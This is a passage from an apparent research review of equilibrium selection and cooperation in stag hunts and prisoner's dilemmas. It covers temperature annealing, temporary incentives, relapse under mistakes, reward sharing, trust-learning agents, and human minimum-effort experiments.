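The figures of 69% and 15% fit a cost of about 0.04 and a critical temperature of about 0.43. If the wasteful technology cost 0.2 more than the efficient one, a temperature of about 0.29 would be enough to destabilise the equilibrium, because a worse equilibrium is easier to destabilise. The equilibrium vanishes abruptly, but the agents take time to move. They move most slowly when the temperature is just above the critical value, so a planner that lowers the temperature too soon can leave them on the wrong side of the threshold.

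Leonardos and colleagues prove that the method also tolerates limited disturbances to the learning process and works when the benefits of using the same technology grow faster than the number of users. They stress that the planner treats both technologies alike, but the game's payoffs favor the efficient one. The wasteful technology gives a higher payoff only when more than (1 + γ)/2 of the population uses it, so the efficient one needs less than half the population to give the higher payoff. The efficient technology is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

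### Why the method fails in the running game

In the running game, hunting stag is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant, and the same procedure leads back to hunting hare. The table shows the share of stag hunters that the population settles at for each temperature.

| Temperature | Starting from all hare | Starting from all stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.35 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
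| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 49% | 49% |

The share of the population hunting stag stays below one half at any temperature, because hare earns 0.5 more than stag when the population is evenly split. That share is below the cooperation threshold of 2/3, so the population goes back to hunting hare when the planner lowers the temperature.

Heating can also destroy existing cooperation. As the temperature rises to about 0.32, the share of stag hunters in a cooperative population falls gradually to 88%. Slightly above that temperature, the cooperative equilibrium disappears and the share drops to 0.2%, and cooling does not restore cooperation.

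In a symmetric two-action game, heating and cooling therefore reaches the payoff-dominant outcome only if that outcome is also risk-dominant, meaning its threshold is below one half. The running game does not meet this condition, so the theorem of Yang, Piliouras and Basanta does not apply to it.

A small payment can remove the obstacle. If the planner pays every stag hunter 0.6, the threshold falls from 67% to 47%. Raising the temperature to just above 0.59 then moves the population from 27% stag hunters to about 90%. Without extra exploration, the planner would have to pay more than 2 if everyone started out hunting hare.

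The planner then has to lower the temperature before it withdraws the payment. Without the payment, the only equilibrium at a temperature of 0.6 has 4% of agents hunting stag. If the temperature first falls below 0.32, most agents keep hunting stag after the payment ends.

### How cooperation relapses

Even a low exploration rate can eventually undo cooperation. In a version of the running game with a finite number of agents, one agent reconsiders its action at each step. It chooses the action that has the higher payoff against the current population, but with a small probability it chooses the other by mistake.

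With 31 agents, hunting stag gives a higher payoff than hunting hare when at least 21 of them hunt stag. So 11 mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice when everyone hunts stag, but it takes 21 to make stag the better choice when everyone hunts hare. Eleven mistakes are much more likely to happen at once than 21. With a mistake rate of 10%, the population spends about 3.5 billion times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag.

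As mistakes become rarer, this imbalance grows, and the share of time that everyone hunts hare approaches 100%. Game theorists call such an outcome stochastically stable. In a large population of identical agents that make mistakes this way, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one, whatever the planner did at the start.

This long-run result does not show how soon cooperation breaks down. When nearly everyone hunts stag, each agent errs independently with probability equal to the mistake rate. Cooperation breaks down only when more than a third of the agents err at once. With a mistake rate of 10%, the chance of this at a given moment is about 1.3% for 10 agents and about 7 in 100 billion for 100 agents.

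The table gives the average time until hare becomes the better choice when all agents start by hunting stag. Time is measured by how often each agent reconsiders its action.

| Agents | Mistakes to leave all stag | Mistakes to leave all hare | Time to relapse, 10% mistakes | Time to relapse, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 34 | 6 |
| 31 | 11 | 21 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 100 | 34 | 67 | 760 million | 200 |

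A planner with 100 agents and a mistake rate of 10% can ignore relapse for practical purposes, but one with 10 agents would have to intervene repeatedly. Doubling the mistake rate to 20% removes most of the protection of a larger population. These figures assume that all agents meet at random and make mistakes independently. If one cause, such as a faulty software update, can make many agents err together, a large population is less safe than the table shows.

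Relapse also requires agents to keep making mistakes once everyone cooperates. In Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes (2024), *Interpersonal trust*, agents keep a moving average of how often their partners cooperate, and the payoffs vary from round to round. The paper proves that the whole population ends up either always cooperating or always defecting. The randomness comes from the payoffs, and an agent with full trust cooperates whatever they are, so the randomness eventually stops disrupting cooperation.

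Chance can still determine which of the two outcomes the population reaches. In simulations by Meylahn and colleagues, chance mattered most in small groups and for agents with short memories. Larger groups, and agents with longer memories, mostly moved in the direction that the payoffs favoured. The paper suggests that where payoffs favour defection, agents may be better off with a short memory, because a lucky run of cooperation can then become permanent.

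A short memory also makes trust easier to lose. In the running example, an agent with full trust that gives the latest round a weight of 0.1 stops hunting stag after seeing four hare hunters in a row. With a weight of 0.02, it stops after seeing 21. A planner could therefore let agents learn quickly during a cooperative phase and more slowly afterwards.

### Learning rules that select the better outcome

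The long-run outcome depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time updates using the Boltzmann formula above, favours the risk-dominant outcome in a stag hunt. Two such agents playing the running game at a temperature of 0.25 spend about 55 times as long hunting hare together as hunting stag together.

Marden and colleagues designed a rule that favours the outcome with the highest total reward. Each agent is either content or discontent:

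- A content agent repeats its action and only rarely experiments.
- A discontent agent chooses at random.
- Whenever anyone's action changes, each agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where ε is a small number and r is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A discontent agent applies the same test in every round.

In the running game, dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them on this scale. With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents that happen to hunt stag together both become content immediately. If they hunt hare together, both become content only 1% of the time, so they usually keep searching until they reach mutual stag hunting. An experiment can disrupt either equilibrium, but the pair soon returns to the better one.

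*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends such rules to games with several steps. The method estimates the long-run value of every combination of actions in each situation, then applies the chosen rule to those values. It was tested in a stag hunt in which both players had to choose stag twice to earn 3.75 each, while hunting hare together earned them 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare, while Marden and colleagues' rule moved towards stag.

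The proofs of Zhang, Zardini and colleagues concern only the long run, and the wait can be extremely long. The guarantee for the rule of Marden and colleagues requires content agents to experiment with probability at most εⁿ, where n is the number of agents. With ε = 0.01, two agents stuck on hare hunting wait about 5,000 rounds for the first experiment, and ten agents wait about 10¹⁹ rounds. A larger ε shortens the wait but weakens the preference for the better outcome. The extension to several steps also requires each agent to observe the others' actions and store a value for every combination of them.

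Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, changes how agents respond to disappointing rewards. Each agent keeps an aspiration level, a running average of what it has earned. A reward at or above this level strengthens the chosen action in proportion to the reward, and a reward below it strengthens the action less. In a stag hunt where mutual stag earns 5 and mutual hare earns 4, agents used to earning 5 respond only weakly to the 3 they get from hunting hare alone. Chasparis proves that only payoff-dominant equilibria are stochastically stable under this rule, but ordinary learners of the same type may settle on the risk-dominant one.

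When a planner withdraws a payment, the original reward will fall short of what such agents expect. But under Chasparis's rule, a reward that falls short still strengthens the action, so stag hunting would become established more slowly but would not be punished.

As with making agents prosocial, a planner can use these rules only if it controls how the agents learn.

### Making some agents more willing to take risks

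Changing the attitudes of some agents requires less control than replacing everyone's learning rule. Mohammadi and colleagues model an agent that values an uncertain payoff Z at:

(1/β) ln E[e^(βZ)]

E stands for the average. If β is close to zero, the agent values Z at its average. If β is positive, the agent is risk-seeking and gives extra weight to high payoffs. In the running game, a risk-seeking agent therefore starts to hunt stag when a smaller share of the population does.

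For mutual stag hunting to be the only stochastically stable outcome in a large population, the intervention has to meet two minimum requirements:

- **Share.** The planner has to change more than a third of the agents, however risk-seeking it makes them.
- **Intensity.** If it changes between one third and two thirds of the agents, their individual threshold has to fall below 1/3, which requires β above 0.57. Even if it changes almost everyone, the threshold has to fall below 1/2, which requires β above 0.28.

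An even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 2 on average, but an agent with β = 0.57 values it at about 2.96, and an agent with β = 0.28 values it at about 2.53.

The minimum share of risk-seeking agents follows from counting mistakes. Suppose the planner makes 34 of 100 agents strongly risk-seeking, with β = 2. If everyone starts out hunting hare, three mistakes are enough for all 34 to switch to stag. The other agents switch only when at least 67 agents hunt stag, so 33 of them must first hunt stag by mistake. Leaving universal stag hunting takes 34 mistakes. With 33 risk-seeking agents, both numbers would be 34, and mutual stag hunting would no longer be the only stable outcome.

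A difference of one mistake matters only when mistakes are extremely rare. There are about 80 million times as many ways to choose 34 agents out of 100 as to choose 33 out of 66, so by a rough estimate, stag hunting dominates only if mistakes are rarer than one in tens of millions. With a mistake rate of 10%, the population would spend nearly all its time split, with the risk-seeking agents hunting stag and the rest hunting hare. The average payoff would be about 2, roughly what agents earn when everyone hunts hare. The planner would then need to change about 45 agents.

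A planner that cannot change existing agents can add new ones, but it must add more than it would have needed to change. Mohammadi and colleagues calculate that it would take 51 additional risk-seeking agents to have the same effect on a population of 100, because all the original agents keep their higher threshold. They do not estimate how long the population would take to reach the better outcome.

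### When partners make errors

Agents that hunt stag depend on their partners, so a partner's errors hurt them more. In the running example, suppose an agent's partner chooses the wrong action a fraction e of the time. An agent in a stag-hunting pair then earns 4 − 4e on average. An agent in a hare-hunting pair earns 2 + e, because its payoff rises from 2 to 3 when its partner hunts stag by mistake.

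| Partner's error rate | Stag hunter earns | Hare hunter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

When the partner errs 30% of the time, the stag hunter loses 30% of its payoff but still earns more than the hare hunter. The incentive to keep hunting stag disappears at an error rate of one third, when the agent could do equally well by switching to hare. Errors can therefore end cooperation while it is still more profitable for both.

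This matters for the experiment in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. When the experimenters made the partner unreliable, stag-hunting agents lost a much larger share of what they had earned with a reliable partner than risk-averse hare hunters did. But with reliable partners, the stag-hunting teams earned about three times as much as the hare-hunting teams, so they would have to lose about two thirds of their return before they earned less than the hare hunters. The game was also easier than the running game, with a threshold of exactly 1/2.

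Agents can sometimes be robust without giving up the better outcome. When the same researchers trained agents to cook together in Overcooked, moderate risk aversion barely reduced the teams' return. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral and slightly risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

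## When mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium

A cooperative phase can have a lasting effect in a stag hunt because an agent that expects cooperation does best by cooperating. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited), defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, however likely the other agent is to cooperate.

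A longer cooperative phase only delays the decline. Under the replicator dynamics, if 99% of the population cooperates when the phase ends, the share of cooperators falls to 50% after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. If the phase lasts until 99.9% cooperate, the fall to 50% takes 6.9 units. Cooperation lasts only if the planner keeps its incentives in place permanently, as Baumann and colleagues' planner would have had to do, or if the agents have a lasting reason to care about later rounds or about each other's rewards.

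### Repetition and retaliation

Agents that keep the same partner can make their future cooperation depend on what the partner does now. Under a rule called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to the present one, which may reflect impatience or the chance that the game continues. Against a partner that uses grim trigger:

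- Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now is worth 4 + δ + δ² + …, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/3 or more, because an agent that defects would gain 1 immediately but lose 2 in every later round.

In the repeated game, whether grim trigger earns more than always defecting also depends on how many players use it. Suppose a share x of a population uses grim trigger, the rest always defect, and players keep the same partner. Grim trigger then earns more than always defecting when x exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ).

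| Value of the next round, δ | Share of grim-trigger agents needed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

A cooperative phase can therefore work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if the agents are ready to retaliate against defection when it ends. If they have learned to cooperate whatever happens, an agent that always defects earns 4 from them in every round.

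The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before doesn't put any future cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) also point out that repetition adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. Always defecting remains the best reply to a partner that always defects.

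Whether retaliation counts as punishment is debatable. A retaliating agent imposes no fine, and its partner still gets the original game's payoff of 1 for mutual defection. The agent may only be protecting itself, since cooperating with a defector would earn it 0. But the partner loses 2 per round because it defected, and only the prospect of that loss deters it from defecting. Retaliation can also do more damage than a fine. If an agent defects once by mistake, a fine of 1.1 reduces its payoff once, whereas under grim trigger both agents lose 2 in every later round. If each agent makes such a mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

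### Building a credible threat among strangers

An agent that meets a different anonymous partner each round cannot retaliate against the one that cheated it. In the early 1990s, the economists Kandori and Ellison showed that cooperation can still survive in the prisoner's dilemma under these conditions. An agent that meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, and its partners do the same. The threat of cooperation collapsing across the group deters the first defection. Agents are willing to carry out this threat because defecting gives them a higher reward in the current round.

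In other games, a victim may prefer not to retaliate. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) gives an example in which sellers choose how much effort to make and buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer chooses expensive | Buyer chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes high effort | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Seller makes low effort | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

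A seller always gains 1 by choosing low effort. Suppose 20 sellers and 20 buyers meet at random, and one seller cheats in the first round. The cheated buyer knows that the other 19 sellers are still honest, so the expensive product will earn the buyer 1.85 on average in the next round, compared with 0.95 for the cheap one. Buying the cheap product would also spread distrust and reduce the buyer's later payoffs. The buyer therefore keeps buying the expensive product, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter sellers from cheating.

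Deb and González-Díaz make the threat credible by delaying it:

1. In a long first phase, sellers make high effort and buyers choose the expensive product. A cheated buyer carries on as before.
2. In a shorter second phase, sellers make low effort and buyers still choose the expensive product. Buyers who met a cheat in the first phase now switch to the cheap product for good.
3. After that, both sides cooperate permanently. An agent that meets a deviation in the second or third phase stops cooperating with everyone.

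A seller who cheats in the first round knows that cooperation will collapse, so the seller's best choice is to keep cheating until the first phase ends. In 60 rounds, the seller would meet about 95% of the 20 buyers. A cheated buyer can therefore infer that nearly all the others have met the same seller and are about to stop cooperating. One buyer who kept cooperating would not prevent the collapse, so each cheated buyer stops. The second phase covers the unlikely case of a buyer who met the cheating seller in every round and so knows that no other buyer did.

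Deb and González-Díaz call the first two phases "trust-building" because in each, one side passes up an immediate gain. The agents know the whole plan from the start, and later cooperation depends on the threat that these phases make credible. The phases do not raise anyone's learned estimate of how likely others are to cooperate.

In an earlier draft of *Enforcing Social Norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2014) estimate that communities of about 20 are large enough for many games. They also explain that their strategies fail if agents make mistakes at a constant rate, because a cheated agent can no longer assume that the cheating began long ago and has already spread, so it may have no reason to retaliate. This is a serious limitation for learning agents, which usually keep exploring.

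By the time a cheated buyer switches to the cheap product, it expects low effort, and switching is its best reply, so the switch looks more like caution than punishment. The plan as a whole is harder to describe as caution, because it is meant to deter cheating. It is also poorly targeted as a penalty, since it eventually ends cooperation for honest sellers too.

### Partnerships that either side can leave

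Retaliation also fails if a defector can leave and find a new partner who knows nothing about its past. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a large population in which either partner can end the relationship after any round. If everyone cooperated with new partners, an agent could defect, leave and start again, earning 4 every time.

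One way to prevent this is to make new relationships start badly. The partners stay together but both defect for the first T rounds, which Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call "trust-building", and then cooperate for as long as the partnership lasts. If either deviates from this pattern, the other leaves. The initial rounds of defection make starting again with a new partner less attractive.

Agents in the model die at random, and y is the probability that both partners survive to the next round. An agent that defects during the cooperative period gains 1 at once, then has to go through T rounds that pay 1 instead of 3. Defecting does not pay if:

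2(y + y² + … + y^T) ≥ 1

The table shows the lowest survival probability at which each number of rounds is enough, and what agents then earn on average over their lives.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest survival probability | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.08 |

When partnerships are short, the rounds that partners wait before cooperating use up most of the gain from cooperation. With a survival probability y of 0.95, one waiting round is enough and agents earn 2.9. However many rounds partners wait, y must be above 1/3, the same lower limit that applies to δ under grim trigger.

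The population can do better if some agents cooperate immediately instead of waiting. In one example, where mutual cooperation pays 55 and exploiting a cooperator pays 60, a stable population has about 88% of agents cooperating immediately and the rest defecting in the first round. The risk of meeting a first-round defector is enough to discourage agents from leaving a cooperative partner. The average payoff is about 54, compared with about 50 if everyone defects in the first round. Difficulty finding a new partner can have the same effect, much as unemployment discourages workers from shirking.

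Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe leaving as "the maximal punishment" a partner can inflict. The agent left behind loses the difference in value between an established partnership and a new one, which they call "trust capital" in an earlier draft, *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005). But an agent that leaves a defector avoids further exploitation and takes nothing from the defector. The defector's loss comes from the way strangers treat every newcomer, including those whose last partner died.

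### Sharing rewards permanently

Agents can also remove the incentive to defect. Suppose each agent passes a share q of its reward to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating still earns 3, because the two transfers cancel out, while defecting earns 4(1 − q). Against a defector, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 1. At q = 1/4, both actions earn the same whatever the other agent does. Above 1/4, cooperating always earns more, so the agents don't need to trust each other or retaliate.

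Willis and colleagues measure how easy cooperation is by the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, which they call the self-interest level. It is 3/4 in this prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 in their versions of chicken and the stag hunt. The stag hunt seems to need more sharing than the prisoner's dilemma because the measure requires cooperation to be the best reply even to a defector. A stag hunter that expects its partner to cooperate needs no transfer, so temporary sharing can be enough in that game.

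Agents in larger groups usually have to share more of their rewards. Suppose an agent loses 1 by cooperating and the others gain a total of 3, divided equally among them. If each of n agents splits what it gives away equally among the others, it can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward. That is 60% with three agents, 25% with ten and 3% with 100. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, the neighbour can pass back a quarter of its reward and keep 75%, whatever the size of the group. Willis and colleagues give a method for finding the best set of transfers, but the number of conditions to check grows from 80 with five agents to more than ten million with 20.

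These formulas apply to games with a simple payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the required share in simulated worlds where agents move around and learn over many steps. They trained selfish agents, then gradually raised the share until the group's total reward was about as high as it would go.

| Environment | Dilemma | Largest share each agent could keep |
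|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, seven agents | Apples stop growing in a patch once agents have picked them all | 29–33% |
| Clean Up, seven agents | Apples grow only if some agents clean a river | 25–29% |

In Commons Harvest, the group's average earnings jumped from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent values an apple it picks two and a half times as much as one picked by another agent. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

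Sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms, a third environment where agents seemed to face a conflict between eating mushrooms that benefit themselves and eating ones that benefit everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so a selfish agent does well in the long run by eating the ones that benefit everyone. Agents trained directly with all the players present did not learn this. A group's poor results therefore don't prove that its members have conflicting incentives.

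The required share also depends on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated limit, though more slowly. Breaking selfish habits seems to take more sharing than preventing them. The experiments did not test whether cooperation would last if sharing stopped. In Commons Harvest, it probably would not, since a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many others cooperated.

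### Contracts and what enforces them

Agents need a binding agreement to share rewards, because each would prefer to receive transfers without making any. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that expect mutual defection have a reason to sign, because the agreement raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3. In chicken, an agent that expects its partner to give way may refuse to sign, because it would get 4 without the agreement and 3 with it.

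Willis and colleagues compare fixed sharing with contracts that specify actions. Under such a contract, an agent could promise to cooperate, pay its partner for cooperating, or give up certain harmful actions. These contracts can be more precise, but in a game with many situations they may have to specify what happens after every combination of actions in each situation, whereas a fixed share requires only one decision before the game starts.

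Possible means of enforcement include courts, concern for reputation, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Artificial agents might also submit programs that act for them and can inspect each other before play begins. All of these require rewards that the agents can transfer. An agent can't transfer a score that exists only inside its training process unless the designer changes that process.

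Willis and colleagues present sharing as an alternative to punishment, with good reason, but it also reduces what a defector earns. The rule is the same for every action, nobody has to identify defectors, and two cooperators earn exactly what they would have earned without it. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents share 30% of their rewards, though, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2.8 instead of 4. Willis and colleagues themselves compare the share to a tax. If a court enforces the agreement, the threat of a penalty remains, but it applies to breaking the contract instead of defecting.

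### Learners that overlook rare threats

Learning agents can respond to a threat only if they have learned that it exists. In *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025), agents act one after another, and each sees only what its predecessor did. Cooperating with its predecessor lowers an agent's payoff by θ, which is between 0 and 1, and the agent gains 1 if its successor cooperates with it. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the successor cooperates by at least θ.

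Each agent relies on a predictive model that groups similar situations together. More groups make the predictions more accurate, but each one adds a penalty c for complexity, as many machine-learning methods do to avoid reading too much into their data. When θ is fixed, the model distinguishes what happens after cooperation from what happens after defection only if:

p(1 − p)θ² ≥ c

Here p is the long-run share of agents that cooperate. If everyone cooperates, the left side is zero, so the model merges the two situations. The agent then concludes that defecting would make no difference to its successor, so it defects.

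With no complexity penalty, everyone could cooperate at any cost θ. With a penalty of 0.04, the limits are much lower.

| Cost of cooperating, θ | Highest sustainable share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| below 0.4 | none |

Cooperation is harder to sustain when it requires only a small sacrifice of payoff. In equilibrium, successors then treat cooperators and defectors only slightly differently, and small differences have no effect in the model. Cooperation is harder still when the sacrifice varies from one run of the game to another. With a penalty of 0.001, agents can then sustain cooperation at no more than seven levels of sacrifice, however many there are.

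A cooperative phase with no defections would give such learners no evidence of how their partners respond to defection, so they could leave it with high trust and no fear of retaliation. Occasional exploration might help by revealing those responses, even though it can undermine cooperation in a stag hunt.

Spiegler analyses equilibria and does not train any agents. The result concerns agents that build a model of others' behaviour, and other learners may behave differently. Spiegler cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high, a form of cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense.

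In this model, a successor that withholds cooperation only declines to give up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else, which is at most a mild punishment. But it treats defectors worse than cooperators, and cooperation depends on agents noticing the difference.

### Agents with an explicit trust score

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, build trust directly into the learner. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning, gives each agent a trust score between −1 and 1, which is not a probability. After each step, the score changes by:

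α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-term trust − current trust)

Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. The last term pulls the score back towards its long-term level, so one bad experience has a limited effect. The agent explores more when its trust fluctuates. It doesn't need to receive messages from other agents or know who they are.

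Chen and colleagues tested the method in the Tower, a building with four floors and one agent on each. A platform carrying four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent can take up to two. If the top two agents take two each, the others get nothing. The agents move to random floors after every round. They earn reward for the food they eat and lose 1 if they starve. The agents eat the same total amount whether they are greedy or restrained, so restraint benefits the group only by preventing starvation.

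With Emergent Trust Learning, the success rate stayed above 90%, while two standard learning methods did not achieve stable cooperation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because the standard learners always explored in 10% of their choices, while the trust-based agents could explore less over time. A separate, better-controlled test on a grid of shared resources added trust to the same underlying learner. This reduced conflicts and left more resources unharvested.

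In another test, the researchers forced all the agents in the Tower to take two units for the first 200 episodes. The success rate was close to zero during that time but passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes, so the agents overcame a bad start. But they had not learned to cooperate before the greedy period, so the test does not show whether they could rebuild cooperation after a breakdown.

The researchers also entered the method in a tournament of 500-round repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Opponents included agents that always cooperated, always defected, or changed their behaviour partway through. Emergent Trust Learning had the highest success rate, defined as the share of games in which it averaged more than 2.5 points per round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points and exploiting a cooperator gave 5, so an agent could also succeed by exploiting others. Chen and colleagues report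 that much of the method's reward against cooperative opponents came from mutual cooperation.

Against defectors, the agent lost some early rounds and then cooperated less as its trust fell. This is closer to self-protection than to punishment, because the trust rule isn't designed to change the opponent's behaviour. An opponent that learns from its rewards would still get less reward from defecting as the agent's trust fell. In the Tower, the agents don't know who took too much food and change floors every round, so if an agent that has lost trust takes more for itself, whoever happens to be below gets less.

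## Temporary fines, bonuses and trust in human groups

Unlike most of the learners described so far, people can often work out why a planner has introduced an incentive, and they can expect others to work it out too. Economists have tested how much this matters by letting groups settle on a bad equilibrium, adding an incentive for a while and then removing it.

Most of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt for several players with more than two levels of effort. The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's return, just as the slowest worker sets the speed of an assembly line. Each player pays for their own effort, so any effort above the group's lowest is wasted.

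In the version that Brandts and Cooper (2006) used in *A Change Would Do You Good*, four "employees" each choose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earn:

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the group

B is the bonus rate, which starts at 6. The table shows some of the resulting payoffs.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 0 | Lowest effort is 20 | Lowest effort is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | – |
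| 20 | 100 | 220 | – |
| 40 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

The group is in equilibrium whenever all four employees choose the same effort, and the equilibrium at 40 is payoff-dominant. But an employee who moves from 0 to 40 gains only 40 if the other three do the same, and loses 200 if any of them stays at 0. Moving therefore raises the employee's expected payoff only if the chance that all three follow is above 5/6. If the three decide independently, each must be more than 94% likely to move.

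### Why groups sink to low effort

Larger groups are much worse at coordinating on high effort. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from earlier experiments with seven effort levels. By the fifth round, everyone chose the top level in 86% of pairs, 18% of groups of three and no group of six or more. In all 14 groups of eight or more, at least one person chose the bottom level.

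In the standard version of that game, a player who chooses the top level instead of the bottom one gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses the top and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses the bottom. Choosing the top therefore pays off on average only if there is more than an even chance that all the others will choose it too. To reach an even chance, each other player must be 50% likely to choose the top in a group of two, 71% in a group of three and 94% in a group of 12.

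People often start with fairly high effort and cut it when they see that someone else has done less. In Brandts and Cooper's 2004 draft, average effort fell from 20.9 to 8.3 over the first ten rounds.

*Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) describes a rule that extends risk dominance to this game. The rule selects the highest effort only if the number of players is smaller than b/c, where b is the benefit from each unit of the group's lowest effort and c is the cost of each unit of a player's own effort. This ratio is 1.2 with a bonus of 6 and 2.8 with a bonus of 14, so the rule does not select the highest effort for a group of four at either bonus.

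### A higher bonus, then a lower one

Brandts and Cooper kept people in the same groups of four for 30 rounds and showed them all four members' efforts after each round. The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. For the next ten, it rose to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups and stayed at 6 in ten others. Participants didn't know the later bonuses in advance. These numbers come from the 2004 draft.

By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 groups. Raising the bonus increased the lowest effort in 33 of 48 groups, while the average hardly changed in the groups whose bonus stayed the same. Of the 38 groups whose lowest effort was 0 when their bonus rose, 15 had all four members at full effort by round 20, and 11 still had a lowest effort of 0.

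A larger bonus did not help more. All four members reached full effort in 7 of the 24 stuck groups with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of the 14 stuck groups with a bonus of 8 or 10. The larger bonus also reduced the firm's earnings at full effort, from 900 per round with a bonus of 10 to 260 with a bonus of 14. The firm earned 100 per round when effort was 0.

After ten rounds at 14, the bonus fell to 10 in nine groups and back to 6 in ten others. The average lowest effort rose in the groups whose bonus fell to 10. In the groups whose bonus fell to 6, it dropped sharply but stayed above its original level. Eight of those ten groups had a lowest effort above 0 before the cut, and four of them kept or recovered their level while the other four declined.

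At full effort, the cut from 14 to 6 reduced each employee's pay from 560 to 240. Everyone in two groups nevertheless stayed at full effort, so people do not always treat the end of a bonus as a punishment for cooperating. In the other six groups, at least one person reduced their effort immediately. Two of these groups recovered because the remaining members did not reduce theirs, and the other four declined after some of the remaining members did so in response.

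### Flat rewards and flat penalties

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*, also let groups reach the inefficient equilibrium first, then gave the whole group a flat reward or penalty depending on its result. The incentives varied in whether they were worth real money or were nominal, and in whether they applied only to the best outcome or to several. According to Dong and colleagues, the underlying payoffs were the same as in Brandts and Cooper's game with a bonus of 6.

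Every type of incentive improved coordination while it was in force. Once the incentives ended, groups tended to return to low effort.

| | Brandts and Cooper | Hamman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Bonus for each unit of the group's lowest effort | Flat reward or penalty for the whole group |
| Sizes tested | Bonus rises from 6 to 8, 10 or 14 | Substantial or nominal |
| While in force | Lowest effort rose in 33 of 48 groups | All types improved coordination |
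| After complete removal | 4 of 8 groups kept or recovered their level | Groups tended to return to low effort |

The two papers' results are closer to each other than their summaries suggest. Brandts and Cooper recommend temporary incentives as "shock therapy", but some of their best results came from groups that kept part of the increase in incentives. When the whole increase ended, half of the groups that had room to decline did so.

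### Explanations for the difference

Cutting the bonus only partway leaves a group more room for error. With a bonus of 14, full effort is an employee's best choice if the chance that all three others also give full effort is above 36%. That threshold rises to 50% with a bonus of 10 and 83% with a bonus of 6. Suppose an employee starts out certain that the others will give full effort, and updates this belief by a moving average with a weight of 0.1 on the latest round. If one of the others then drops to zero effort, the employee gives up after ten such rounds with a bonus of 14, seven with a bonus of 10 and two with a bonus of 6.

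The form of the incentive may also matter. Paying each employee a flat 160 when all four choose 40 lowers the required chance from 83% to 50%, exactly as a bonus of 10 does. Fining everyone 160 whenever the group falls short has the same effect. But a bonus on every unit of effort also rewards a group for moving from 0 to 10, whereas the flat incentives depend only on whether the group reaches 40. Many of Brandts and Cooper's groups began with intermediate efforts and worked their way up, so their members saw others respond to them. A group that jumps to full effort because of a flat reward learns less about what its members will do without it.

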